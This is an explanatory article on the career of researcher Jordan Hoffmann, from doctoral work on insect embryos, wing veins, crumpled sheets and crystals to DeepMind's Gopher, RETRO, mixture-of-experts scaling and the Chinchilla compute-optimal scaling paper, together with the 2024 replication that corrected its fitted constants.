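# Jordan Hoffmann: from computational science to DeepMind, Inflection AI and Microsoft

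## Who is Jordan Hoffmann, and what did Hoffmann study before language models?

Jordan Hoffmann is an applied mathematician and AI researcher, and the first-named author of a 2022 paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, on how to divide computing power between a language model's size and its training text. Researchers usually call it the Chinchilla paper, after the model that came with it; its main result was that size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Hoffmann took two bachelor's degrees at Johns Hopkins University in 2014, completed a doctorate at Harvard in 2020 and joined DeepMind that year, then moved to the start-up Inflection AI in 2022 and to Microsoft AI in 2024. (Reid Hoffman, who co-founded Inflection AI, is a different person.)

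A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The number of parameters is the network's size. Training adjusts the parameters over many examples to bring the output closer to the desired output. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, which researchers measure in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Loss measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The terms "parameters" and "loss" apply to any neural network, including the small ones that Hoffmann trained on creases and crystals.

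Jordan Hoffmann has degrees in physics and mathematics from Johns Hopkins and held the US Department of Energy's Computational Science Graduate Fellowship from 2014 to 2018, according to a profile by the Krell Institute, which runs the fellowship. During a 2016 practicum at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Hoffmann worked on software for piecing together DNA from mixed samples of organisms. Hoffmann's doctoral adviser at Harvard was Christopher Rycroft, who works on mathematical modelling and scientific computation.

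Hoffmann's dissertation, *Crickets, Cross-Veins, Crumpling, Crystals, and Computers* (April 2020), covers an odd collection of subjects. Hoffmann describes their common aim as finding "simple rules/patterns about seemingly complex systems". The chapters move from conventional measurement and simulation towards machine learning.

### Cricket embryos and insect wings

An insect embryo begins as one large cell, in which nuclei divide and spread out before any walls form between them. Hoffmann studied what determines where each nucleus goes and how fast it moves. Hoffmann presented the problem to other fellows in a 2016 talk, *Using Computation to Understand Insect Embryogenesis*. By the time of a second talk, *How to Build a Bug* (2018), the project was collecting several terabytes of microscope footage. The full results came out in 2022, long after Hoffmann had left Harvard.

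Donoughe, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Nuclear speed and cycle length co-vary with local density*, filmed cricket embryos with fluorescent nuclei and tracked the nuclei through space. Crowding turned out to account for much of the motion. If $\rho$ is the number of nuclei within 150 micrometres, the speed $v$ of a nucleus soon after a division roughly follows

$$v = v_0\, e^{-\rho/\rho_0},$$

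with $\rho_0$ about 30. Thirty extra neighbours therefore cut the speed to a little over a third. Later in the division cycle the nuclei hardly move, and crowding matters much less.

Some other cause that varies with density, such as a chemical signal at one end of the egg, could also have produced the fitted curve. To test this, the team tied a human hair around embryos and pinched them, which crowded the nuclei earlier than usual. With 200 nuclei present, the median speed was 0.68 micrometres per minute in pinched embryos and 0.93 in normal ones, and both groups fell on the same curve of speed against density. Nuclei that squeezed past the hair into empty space sped up, then slowed as the space filled. Each group had only three embryos, but this change in speed is hard to explain by position or age alone. The team also built a simulation in which a cloud around each nucleus pulls it along,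 and neighbouring clouds limit one another's growth. The simulation reproduced most of the cricket data, but it gave arrangements unlike those of real fruit flies when run in an egg of their shape, so the rule does not apply to all insects.

Hoffmann also studied a similar question about a finished pattern, the veins of insect wings. A dragonfly's thick primary veins match on its left and right wings, but the fine secondary veins differ on every wing. In *A simple developmental model recapitulates complex insect wing venation patterns* (2018), Hoffmann, Donoughe and colleagues digitised 468 wings from 232 species and measured more than 150,000 of the small cells that the veins enclose. The number of cells rises with wing area as a power law with an exponent below 1, so a wing with twice the area has less than twice as many cells, and those cells are larger on average.

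In their simple model of how the pattern forms, primary veins divide the young wing into regions. Within each region, evenly spaced centres send out a signal that blocks vein growth, and veins form where the signal is weakest, midway between neighbouring centres. The wing then stretches unevenly into its adult shape. A first version without the stretching made the cells too round, and adding it brought the simulated wings close to real ones. Hoffmann and colleagues at first took the number of centres from the wing they were simulating, which makes the match less impressive than it looks. To avoid relying on that number, they measured how cell size varies with the thickness of nearby primary veins in two dragonfly species, and used the relation to simulate a third. The simulated wings differed from one another about as much as real left and right wings do. The model still fails where cell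 size changes sharply across a region or where secondary veins line up end to end, and nobody has identified the blocking signal.

A follow-up paper by Salcedo, Hoffmann and colleagues, *Computational analysis of size, shape and structure of insect wings* (2019), extended the measurements to 789 wings from 24 insect orders. It mainly provides a data set and tools. The team also tried to sort the vein junctions into clusters but found the resulting groups difficult to interpret.

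The cricket and wing papers most resemble Hoffmann's later work at DeepMind. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its amount of training text or its compute. Fitting one involves roughly the same work as in those papers, which is to take many measurements and look for a curve with very few constants. I would not read more into the resemblance than that, since curve-fitting is routine for any applied mathematician.

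### Crumpled sheets

A crumpled sheet, once opened out, has a network of creases made up of ridges, which fold one way, and valleys, which fold the other. Physicists knew some statistics of these networks, such as how many creases of a given length to expect, but knew little about where the creases lie relative to one another. In *Machine Learning in a data-limited regime* (2018), published in *Science Advances* in 2019, Hoffmann, Bar-Sinai and colleagues tested whether a neural network could work out where the ridges are from the valleys alone. If it could, the arrangement must have some order, even if nobody could yet describe it.

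The data came from an earlier experiment. Researchers rolled ten-centimetre squares of Mylar, a thin plastic film, into cylinders, crushed them lengthwise, opened them and scanned the surface with a laser, repeating the process between 4 and 24 times per sheet. That gave 506 scans of 31 sheets, a tiny dataset for machine learning. Each repeat scan also added little new information, because creases are permanent and successive scans of one sheet look much alike. The first attempts showed "little to no predictive power" because the network picked up peculiarities of the training scans that did not hold for new ones. Getting many more scans was impractical, since ten thousand would have taken thousands of hours in the laboratory, and simulating a crumpled sheet took longer than crumpling a real one.

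The team could simulate flat-folding with little computation. In flat-folding, someone folds a sheet repeatedly along straight lines and keeps every facet flat. The folds follow known rules. At each point where creases meet, the numbers of ridges and valleys differ by two (Maekawa's theorem), and alternate angles around the point add up to 180 degrees (Kawasaki's theorem). A computer can generate as many examples as needed. The simulated sheets also helped the team debug the method, because with the crumpled scans alone they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the network, the amount of data or the task itself.

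The network took in an image of the valleys and produced, for every pixel $i$, an estimate $\hat{Y}_i$ of the distance to the nearest ridge. Training reduced the loss

$$L = \sum_i (\hat{Y}_i - Y_i)^2,$$

where $Y_i$ is the true distance. Predicting a distance works better than predicting the ridge itself, because a ridge is so thin that a near miss would count as a complete miss and give the training nothing to correct. On simulated folds the network placed about 90% of the pixels nearest to a ridge in the right class, out of three classes: near, middle and far. Real folded sheets were harder, since scans have smudges and gaps, and the team had to add artificial noise of a similar kind to the simulated images.

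For crumpled sheets, the network did best when trained on a mix of 30% real scans and 70% noisy simulated folds. Using only scans made its predictions blurry, while using only folds made it draw long straight creases not found in crumpled sheets. With the mix, it classified the near and far regions correctly 50% to 60% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing among three equal classes. The valleys partly reveal where the ridges are, so a stricter baseline is a map of distances to the valleys. On four sample scans, that map had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.52 with the true ridge map, compared with 0.54 to 0.74 for the network's prediction.

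Hoffmann and colleagues found decent evidence that crumpled and folded sheets share some geometry beyond straight lines. At a referee's suggestion, they tested whether the folds had helped only by supplying many crossing straight lines. They broke the folding rules by shuffling which creases were ridges and shifting the points where creases meet, then trained the network again. Loss on crumpled sheets rose by about 35% on average. For this test, the paper gives the mix as 70% real and 30% simulated, the reverse of what it gives elsewhere.

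The team did not find out what that geometry is. They altered single pixels and deleted whole creases to see what the prediction depended on, and found that its sensitive spots were not where new creases tended to form. Separate work on the same data gave a physical explanation for another regularity, the logarithmic growth of total crease length under repeated crumpling. Rycroft (2021), in *The physics of crumpling*, described the model, which treats crumpling as the breaking of a sheet into ever smaller flat facets.

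### Crystals

Hoffmann did the fourth project at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. The long-term goal was to search for new materials for batteries or solar panels. Programs that propose new drug molecules usually represent a molecule as a string of characters or a graph of bonds. Neither captures a crystal, because a crystal's properties depend on how its atoms are arranged in space.

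In *Data-Driven Approach to Encoding and Decoding 3-D Crystal Structures*, Hoffmann, Maestrati and colleagues (2019) represented 46,744 known crystals as clouds of density, each in a cube of 30 × 30 × 30 cells, with heavier atoms appearing denser. One network compressed those 27,000 values into 300 numbers and rebuilt the cloud from them, and a second located the atoms in the rebuilt cloud and identified their elements. For single repeating units, the method placed nearly 99% of atoms within half an ångström (a twenty-billionth of a metre) of their correct positions. It identified 66% of elements correctly from nearly 100 possibilities, and most errors were off by only one or two places in the periodic table.

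Such a code is meant to turn new sets of 300 numbers into new crystals. Random sets gave atoms at realistic distances from each other, but Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that the method could not yet produce physically stable structures, so it is still far from finding materials.

### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

Hoffmann's other project at Mila was a new kind of network. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) lists Hoffmann third and notes that Hoffmann and Shagun Sodhani contributed equally. Mila's alumni page, *Jordan Hoffmann*, records it as a spotlight paper at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning meeting.

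Goyal and colleagues started from the idea that most things in the world behave independently most of the time. Two balls bouncing in a box, for example, affect each other only when they collide. An ordinary recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward, mixes all of its memory at every step, so a change in one part of the world can disrupt its predictions about the rest. Their model instead splits the memory into modules with separate parameters. At each step, every module scores how relevant the input is to its current state. The highest-scoring modules update their memory, and the others keep theirs unchanged. The active modules can then read from any of the others before the next step.

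In one test, the network had to read a short sequence, wait through blank inputs and then reproduce it. After training with 50 blank steps, the modular network still had a loss of 0.00 with 200. The loss rose to at least 3.56 for the LSTM, a standard recurrent network, and to 0.54 for a transformer, the design behind most current language models. In another test, networks trained on images of handwritten digits 14 pixels wide, read one pixel at a time. On images 19 pixels wide, the modular network got 73.4% right with four of its six modules active, against 51.6% for the transformer. With five active, its accuracy fell to 43.1%, below the larger LSTM's 52.2%, so the gain depended a good deal on how many modules were active.

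The modular network also predicted the motion of bouncing balls better than an LSTM when the number of balls changed after training, and doubling the LSTM's size hardly narrowed the gap. Replacing an LSTM with the modules raised scores across much of a suite of Atari video games. Both used the same training settings, and the team said it was not trying to beat highly tuned systems.

A mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, also runs only part of its network at each step. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research on such models and note that those designs generally ran one expert at a time, whereas several of their own modules could be active together and exchange information.

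## What did Hoffmann work on in DeepMind's language-model team?

Hoffmann interned at DeepMind while still at Harvard, then joined as a research scientist in 2020. The year and job title come from news reports of Hoffmann's later appointment at Microsoft: McKay's *Microsoft Announces New AI Hub in London* and OODA Loop's *microsoft ai gets a new london hub*, which carries a TechCrunch story. Microsoft (2024) named DeepMind as a former employer but gave no dates.

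Neural networks ordinarily compute with single numbers. During the internship, *AlgebraNets* (Hoffmann, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) replaced each number with a small group of numbers, such as a 2 × 2 matrix, and multiplied these groups using matrix algebra. A layer built this way can have a quarter of the parameters of an ordinary layer and use half the arithmetic. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, networks of 2 × 2 matrices matched ordinary ones with fewer parameters and no more arithmetic. Earlier researchers had reported savings from complex numbers on small image sets, but those savings did not carry over to ImageNet. Simon Osindero, Karen Simonyan and Erich Elsen, who co-wrote the paper, later worked with Hoffmann on language models.

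DeepMind's language-model group of 2021 and 2022 is known mainly from the author lists of its papers. The three papers discussed below have 80, 28 and 26 authors, and twenty people, including Hoffmann, appear on all three. Seventeen of those twenty are also listed on the Chinchilla paper, according to the computer-science bibliography dblp. So the group had a fairly stable core of researchers and engineers, and many more people worked on the largest project.

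### Gopher

In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) trained six transformers with 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. The largest, named Gopher, had more parameters than OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, which had 175 billion. Gopher's parameters and the running totals that training keeps for them took up 2.5 terabytes, but each processor core had only 16 gigabytes of memory, so a good part of the project was engineering to spread one model over many chips.

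The team trained all six models on 300 billion tokens from MassiveText, its 10.5-terabyte collection of web pages, books, news and code. That came to nearly 7,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and about one for Gopher, which the Chinchilla paper soon showed was far too few.

The team tested the models on 152 tasks. Other groups had published language-model results for 124 of them, and Gopher beat the best of those results on 100. Its largest gains were in reading comprehension and knowledge-heavy subjects. Gopher scored 71.6% on a reading exam for high-school pupils, compared with 47.9% for Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters. It scored 60% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3 and an estimated 89.8% for human experts.

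Those comparisons mix the effect of size with that of better training text. To isolate size, Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with the best of their own smaller models:

| Improvement over the best smaller model | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| More than 25% | 79 |
| Up to 25% | 57 |
| None, or a decline | 16 |

Size made a large difference on the high-school reading exam, where the 7.1-billion-parameter model got only 30.6%, not far above guessing. It helped much less in mathematics and logical reasoning, and Gopher did worse than smaller models on abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. In fact-checking without supplied evidence, larger models got better at telling true claims from false ones but not at telling false claims from claims that nobody could settle. Rae and colleagues concluded that the larger models simply knew more facts. Larger models were also more likely to answer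 a toxic prompt with toxic text, though they were better at recognising it.

The team wrote that size seemed to "unlock" some abilities. The experiment is weak evidence of a sudden change, because it included no model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. An ability that grew steadily across that forty-fold gap would have produced the same results.

Hoffmann is the fifth of the 80 authors, and this is the one paper of the three with a detailed statement of who did what. It lists Hoffmann under ten headings, including the design of the model and training strategy, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on narrower data), the coordination of results and the tests of common sense. Hoffmann's name comes first under two of them:

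- **Distillation and warm starting.** Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Warm starting begins the training of one model from the parameters of another, already trained. Both are attempts to save computation.
- **Lessons learned from lower-precision training.** The team stored Gopher's parameters in a 16-bit format to save memory. Small updates can vanish in such a coarse format, so the software rounded up or down at random, which preserves them on average. The team later found that this did not fully make up for the lost precision.

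Hoffmann is also credited under sparse training, which sets many parameters to zero to reduce computation but had brought no overall gain by the time of publication. Together with *AlgebraNets*, the credits suggest that Hoffmann specialized in getting more out of a given amount of computation, though being named first under a heading does not necessarily mean doing most of the work. The tests of common sense led to a separate paper, *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and five colleagues.

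Gopher was among the leading language models only briefly. Chinchilla outperformed it in March 2022 with a quarter of the parameters, and by 2026 Gopher mattered mostly as a reference point in the history of scaling.

Rae and colleagues called the plain transformer "likely a transitory stage as more efficient architectures are developed". They discussed two alternatives, and the group published a paper on each within a few months.

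### RETRO

A language model has to store whatever it knows in its parameters, which is one reason why larger models do better. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, tried to separate knowledge from size by letting the model look up text while predicting. They called the result RETRO, for Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer. It works as follows:

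1. **Build the database.** The team cut a huge collection of text into chunks of 64 tokens. BERT, an earlier Google language model, turned each chunk into a list of numbers that reflects its content. The database stores that list as a key, together with the chunk and the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document.
2. **Search.** RETRO splits its input, up to 2,048 tokens, into chunks of the same length. For each input chunk $C$ it finds the stored chunks $N$ with the smallest distance
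$$d(C,N) = \lVert \mathrm{BERT}(C) - \mathrm{BERT}(N) \rVert_2^2 .$$
In training it used the two nearest and skipped any from the document it was reading, since those could contain the answer.
3. **Read.** A small second network, the encoder, processes the retrieved passages and their continuations in the light of the input chunk.
4. **Predict.** The main network predicts the next chunk while drawing on the encoded passages in every third layer, from the sixth layer on. Passages found for one chunk help only with the text after it, so the first chunk gets no help, and the model never searches with words it has yet to predict.

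The continuations are useful because text that followed a similar passage elsewhere is often a good guide to what comes next. Searching by chunk also made the database much smaller. For Wikipedia alone, an earlier method that stored a key for every token needed 15 terabytes, while RETRO needed 215 gigabytes. Searching the whole database of nearly two trillion tokens took about 10 milliseconds.

On the Pile, a public collection of varied texts, a RETRO model with 7.5 billion parameters predicted better than both Gopher and the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 on most of the test sets. Retrieval improved models of every size from about 150 million to 7 billion parameters, and on some data it was worth a roughly tenfold increase in size. It did not help with mathematics problems or chat logs from a software forum, probably because the passages it found there were of little use. (Elsewhere the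 paper has RETRO ahead of the ordinary model on every test set, so its account of these two is inconsistent.)

Comparing models by parameter count makes RETRO look somewhat better than it is, because the count excludes its database, which took 93 terabytes at full size. A model that can search its training text also gains more than others when that text contains test passages. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, Borgeaud and colleagues found that perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, fell from 22.96 without retrieval to 3.92 with the full database. They attributed part of that drop to overlap between the test articles and the training text.

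The team checked how much of the gain came from copying. When they counted only test chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the closest training passages, RETRO still beat the model without retrieval. It also did better on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after the team collected its data. Retrieval therefore helped beyond copying, though by less than in the headline figures. In question answering, RETRO got 45.5% of answers right, compared with 30.4% for the model without retrieval and 54.7% for a rival system.

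The team could also add retrieval to a model that was already trained. It froze the existing parameters and trained only the new parts, less than 10% of the total in the largest model, on 3% of the usual number of training sequences. The resulting model performed nearly as well as a RETRO model trained from scratch.

Hoffmann is third of the 28 authors on the RETRO paper. Only Borgeaud, Arthur Mensch, Hoffmann and Laurent Sifre have a dagger next to their names. This mark usually indicates equal contribution or a contact author, and either would make Hoffmann one of the project's main contributors. The main text does not list who did what, so no particular idea or experiment in RETRO can be credited to Hoffmann alone.

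By 2025–2026, AI products routinely looked things up, but they mostly did it by adding the retrieved text to the model's input. RETRO's purpose-built layers had not become standard.

### Scaling laws for mixtures of experts

The other alternative was mixture of experts. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has several versions of some layers, called experts, each with different parameters. A small component called the router chooses which expert handles each token. With 64 experts and one chosen per token, a routed layer has 64 times the parameters of the original layer but does almost the same amount of arithmetic.

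Size now has two meanings, the total number of parameters and the number active for each token, and existing scaling laws had only one. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, set out to find a law that covers both. They trained 168 models, combining six base sizes with between 2 and 512 experts, plus dense models for comparison. The largest had about 200 billion parameters in total. They also compared three kinds of router:

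- **A learned router** scores the experts for each token, and a balancing step spreads the tokens evenly among them.
- **A fixed rule** divides the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and uses the remainder to pick one. Nothing is learned.
- **Reinforcement learning** rewards the router when the model gives a high probability to the correct next token.

If $N$ is the number of active parameters, $E$ the number of experts and $L$ the loss, the fitted law is

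$$\log L = a\log N + b\log \hat{E} + c\,\log N \log \hat{E} + d .$$

Here $\hat{E}$ is an adjusted count of experts. It follows $E$ over the middle of the range but levels off at a maximum, because adding experts eventually stops helping. For the learned router, the best of the three, $a$ was −0.082, $b$ was −0.108 and $c$ was 0.009. The negative $a$ and $b$ mean that loss falls as the model gets larger or gains experts. The positive $c$ means that adding experts helps less when the base model is larger. With these values, doubling $\hat{E}$ lowers the loss by about 2.5% for a base model of 100 million parameters, and by a little under 2% for one of a billion.

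The law also gives the size of the dense model with the same loss as any routed model. A routed model with one billion active parameters and 128 experts matches a dense model of roughly four billion parameters, but takes about as much compute to run as a dense model of one billion. Routing lowered the loss at every size the team tried, and even the fixed routing rule followed a law of the same form. Clark and colleagues recommended 64 or 128 experts, with one active per token.

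Clark and colleagues also predicted that routing would stop helping once the base model passed 937 billion parameters for the learned router, or about 85 billion for the other two. This forecast deserves little confidence. The largest base model they describe had 1.3 billion parameters, and the first figure is about 700 times that. They also concluded that routing could never produce a model better than a dense one of the cutoff size, but this depends on the levelling-off in $\hat{E}$, which barely improved the fit (for the learned router, the prediction error went from 0.0060 to 0.0058). Every model, whatever its size, trained on 130 billion tokens. They warned that the numbers hold only for that amount and expected the cutoff to rise with more text.

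Hoffmann's role in this paper is the least clear. Hoffmann is listed sixth of 26 authors, after four who share first authorship, and the main text does not say what each author contributed. The author list shows that Hoffmann took part in a large study of scaling laws just before the Chinchilla paper, but not that Hoffmann came up with the law itself.

Mixture of experts had become a common design for large models by 2025. *RouterEval*, published that year, still cited the paper by Clark and colleagues among work on scaling laws for these models.

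## What did the Chinchilla paper find, and does it still hold?

Clark and colleagues' law did not settle how much text a model needs. A laboratory usually knows its training compute in advance, because it knows how many chips it has and for how long, and it can rarely afford to train a very large model twice. It can use the compute for more parameters or more tokens. In the Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked which split gives the lowest loss.

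In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, largely at OpenAI, published a scaling law relating loss to model size. They advised spending most of any extra compute on size. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger but training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Before Chinchilla, developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher were all trained on 300 billion tokens, and the still larger Megatron-Turing NLG was trained on only 270 billion.

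### Estimating the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the best way to split a fixed compute budget between model size and training tokens.

One estimate came from training curves. The team trained each size of model four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest, and recorded the loss throughout. For each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and how many tokens it had trained on.

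For another estimate, the team chose nine amounts of compute, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes at each, giving larger models fewer tokens to keep the total compute the same. Plotting loss against model size for each amount gives a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest were trained on too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best model size for that amount of compute.

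Finally, they fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from limited size, and the third is that from limited training. $A$ and $B$ set how large those two terms are, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The paper gives $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

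To get the best split from this, one also needs the cost of training. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and computing the adjustments takes about four more operations. Training compute is therefore $C \approx 6ND$. Substituting $D = C/(6N)$ into the formula and finding the lowest loss gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{a}, \quad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{b}, \quad a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}, \quad b = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

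If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, and model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the model should then have about 3.2 times as many parameters and train on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

| Estimate | $a$ (size) | $b$ (tokens) | Best size for Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion |
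| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | not given |

All three estimates are far from Kaplan's. The fixed-budget method also gave similar values of $a$ on two other datasets, 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for code. According to the training curves, a model the size of GPT-3 needed 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

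Hoffmann and colleagues partly attributed the disagreement to how Kaplan's group trained its models. Developers gradually shrink the adjustments to a model's parameters on a schedule during training. Partway through a long schedule, a model's loss is higher than if the schedule had been set to end there. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for every model, so it underestimated what shorter training could achieve. Many of its models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million.

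### Gopher against Chinchilla

To test the prediction, the team trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. The approximation $C \approx 6ND$ gives

$$\text{Gopher: } 6 \times (2.8 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 5.0 \times 10^{23}$$

$$\text{Chinchilla: } 6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23}$$

The paper's figures for Gopher's training compute are 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs and, with a more careful count, 6.3 × 10²³, so the compute gap between the two models is no bigger than the error in the approximation. Gopher was trained on about 1 token per parameter and Chinchilla on 20.

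With the published constants, Gopher's limited size adds about 0.05 to its loss and its limited training text adds 0.25. For Chinchilla, the figures are 0.08 and 0.16. Having a quarter of Gopher's parameters raises Chinchilla's loss by 0.03, while training on more text lowers it by about 0.09.

Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, scoring 67.5% on MMLU (67.6% in the paper's table) against Gopher's 60%. Forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023, over a year later, to reach 63.4%. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It scored 82.3% on the high-school reading exam, against Gopher's 71.6%. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of tests, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%.

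These were leading scores in March 2022, but current models score far higher. Within weeks, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM overtook Chinchilla on a range of tasks, using about five times as much compute. In a DeepMind blog post that April, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, Hoffmann and three colleagues estimated that the best use of PaLM's compute would have been to train a 140-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens.

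Some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher did not come from the way compute was split between parameters and text. The team also changed the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, slightly altered the mix of text and kept a 32-bit copy of the parameters, which avoided the precision problem they had met with Gopher. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the new algorithm and the 32-bit copy clearly improved training. Chinchilla's larger training set was also more likely to contain test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on exams such as MMLU than on text prediction.

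A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of how compute is split between model size and training data. The team trained two models with 10²¹ operations each, one with 4.74 billion parameters, close to Kaplan's recommendation, and one with 2.80 billion, close to their own. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. They had no further tests between that scale and the two large models, which used several hundred times as much compute. They also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute than a power law implies, in which case even their recommended models would be too large.

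### Who gets the credit

The paper lists Hoffmann first among 22 authors but marks him, Sebastian Borgeaud, Arthur Mensch and Laurent Sifre, the last author, as equal contributors. The same four signed the blog post. Chinchilla should therefore not be credited to Hoffmann alone, and the mark does not show who devised which estimate. The version presented at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, keeps the mark but gives contact addresses only for Borgeaud, Mensch and Sifre, which fits with Hoffmann's move to Inflection AI that year.

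### The 2024 replication attempt

The fitted formula had always been slightly out of line with the other two estimates. Four researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tried to reproduce it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, worked without the original data, so they recovered what they could from a scatter plot in the paper. They converted the plot into a file that stores each dot's position and colour as numbers. The position gave a model's size and compute, and the colour gave its loss to within about 0.01. This produced 245 runs out of the 400 or more. They set aside five with very little text per parameter and unusually high loss, then fitted the same formula to the rest:

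$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

The original constants fitted the recovered points badly. They also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two estimates and Chinchilla itself were near 20.

The stated precision was even harder to believe. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for $a$, while Besiroglu and colleagues got a range about 50 times wider from their own fit. Because the width shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, they calculated that a range as narrow as the original would require more than 600,000 runs.

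One of the two causes was rounding. The paper prints $\beta$ as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounding inflates the text term by about 13%. This explained most of the bad fit, but not the narrow range or the 70 tokens per parameter.

The other cause was a mistake in the fitting, which Borgeaud confirmed on Twitter after the first version of the replication came out. The team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. A fitting program stops once improvements become small enough, so the team's stopped before reaching the best values. The same thing happened each time the team refitted the formula to random samples of the data to measure its uncertainty. The constants hardly moved from where they started, so the results looked almost identical. Besiroglu and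 colleagues cite Borgeaud's reply and mention none from Hoffmann.

The correction strengthened the case for the equal-scaling rule. The corrected value of $a$ is 0.51 ± 0.02, and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, so all three estimates now agree. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's limited size and limited training text each add about 0.08 to its loss, which is close to the balance the rule is meant to achieve.

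The ratio is much less certain than the rule. For budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter were consistent with their fit. The faulty constants were already widely used, because the formula is the only one of the three methods that predicts loss for any combination of model size and amount of training text. Besiroglu and colleagues list several studies that relied on them, including some of Epoch AI's own.

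### Later checks

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another discrepancy in the Chinchilla paper. It lists the size and design of 50 models, but a standard formula for counting parameters from the design disagrees with the listed size for every model, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. A slightly altered formula matches the listed size for 44 of the 50. The team refitted the scaling law with the listed sizes and with the sizes from each formula, and the best ratio stayed close to 20 tokens per parameter in all three cases.

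They then distorted the sizes on purpose to see what it would take to break the result:

- **Multiplying every size by the same number** moved the best ratio up or down, but it still stayed constant as compute grew.
- **Adding the same number to every size** made the best ratio rise or fall with compute, which breaks equal scaling.
- **Exaggerating or shrinking the differences between small and large models** also made the ratio drift with compute.
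- **Adding random noise** mostly made the estimates less certain.

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that developers can still rely on Chinchilla, which is fair for errors of the size they found. But they reused the replication's data and code, so their study mainly rules out one kind of bookkeeping error and adds no new evidence about how models behave. Training runs at other laboratories are better evidence of that. Besiroglu and colleagues note that Google's PaLM 2 team also found that model size and training data should grow at roughly the same rate. The Chinese company DeepSeek reached a similar result, though it found that better text lowers the best ratio of data to model size.

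Adding a constant to every model size also helps explain why Kaplan's group got a different answer. A language model contains a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and Kaplan's group left this table out when counting parameters. The table holds more than a third of the 44 million parameters in the smallest model on DeepMind's list, but about 1% of those in the largest. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with small models and without the table, and got exponents close to Kaplan's. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite Porian and colleagues (2024), who traced the gap to the computation used by the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training and how the training settings were tuned for each size. These causes do not include the schedule for shrinking the adjustments, which Hoffmann and colleagues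 had stressed.

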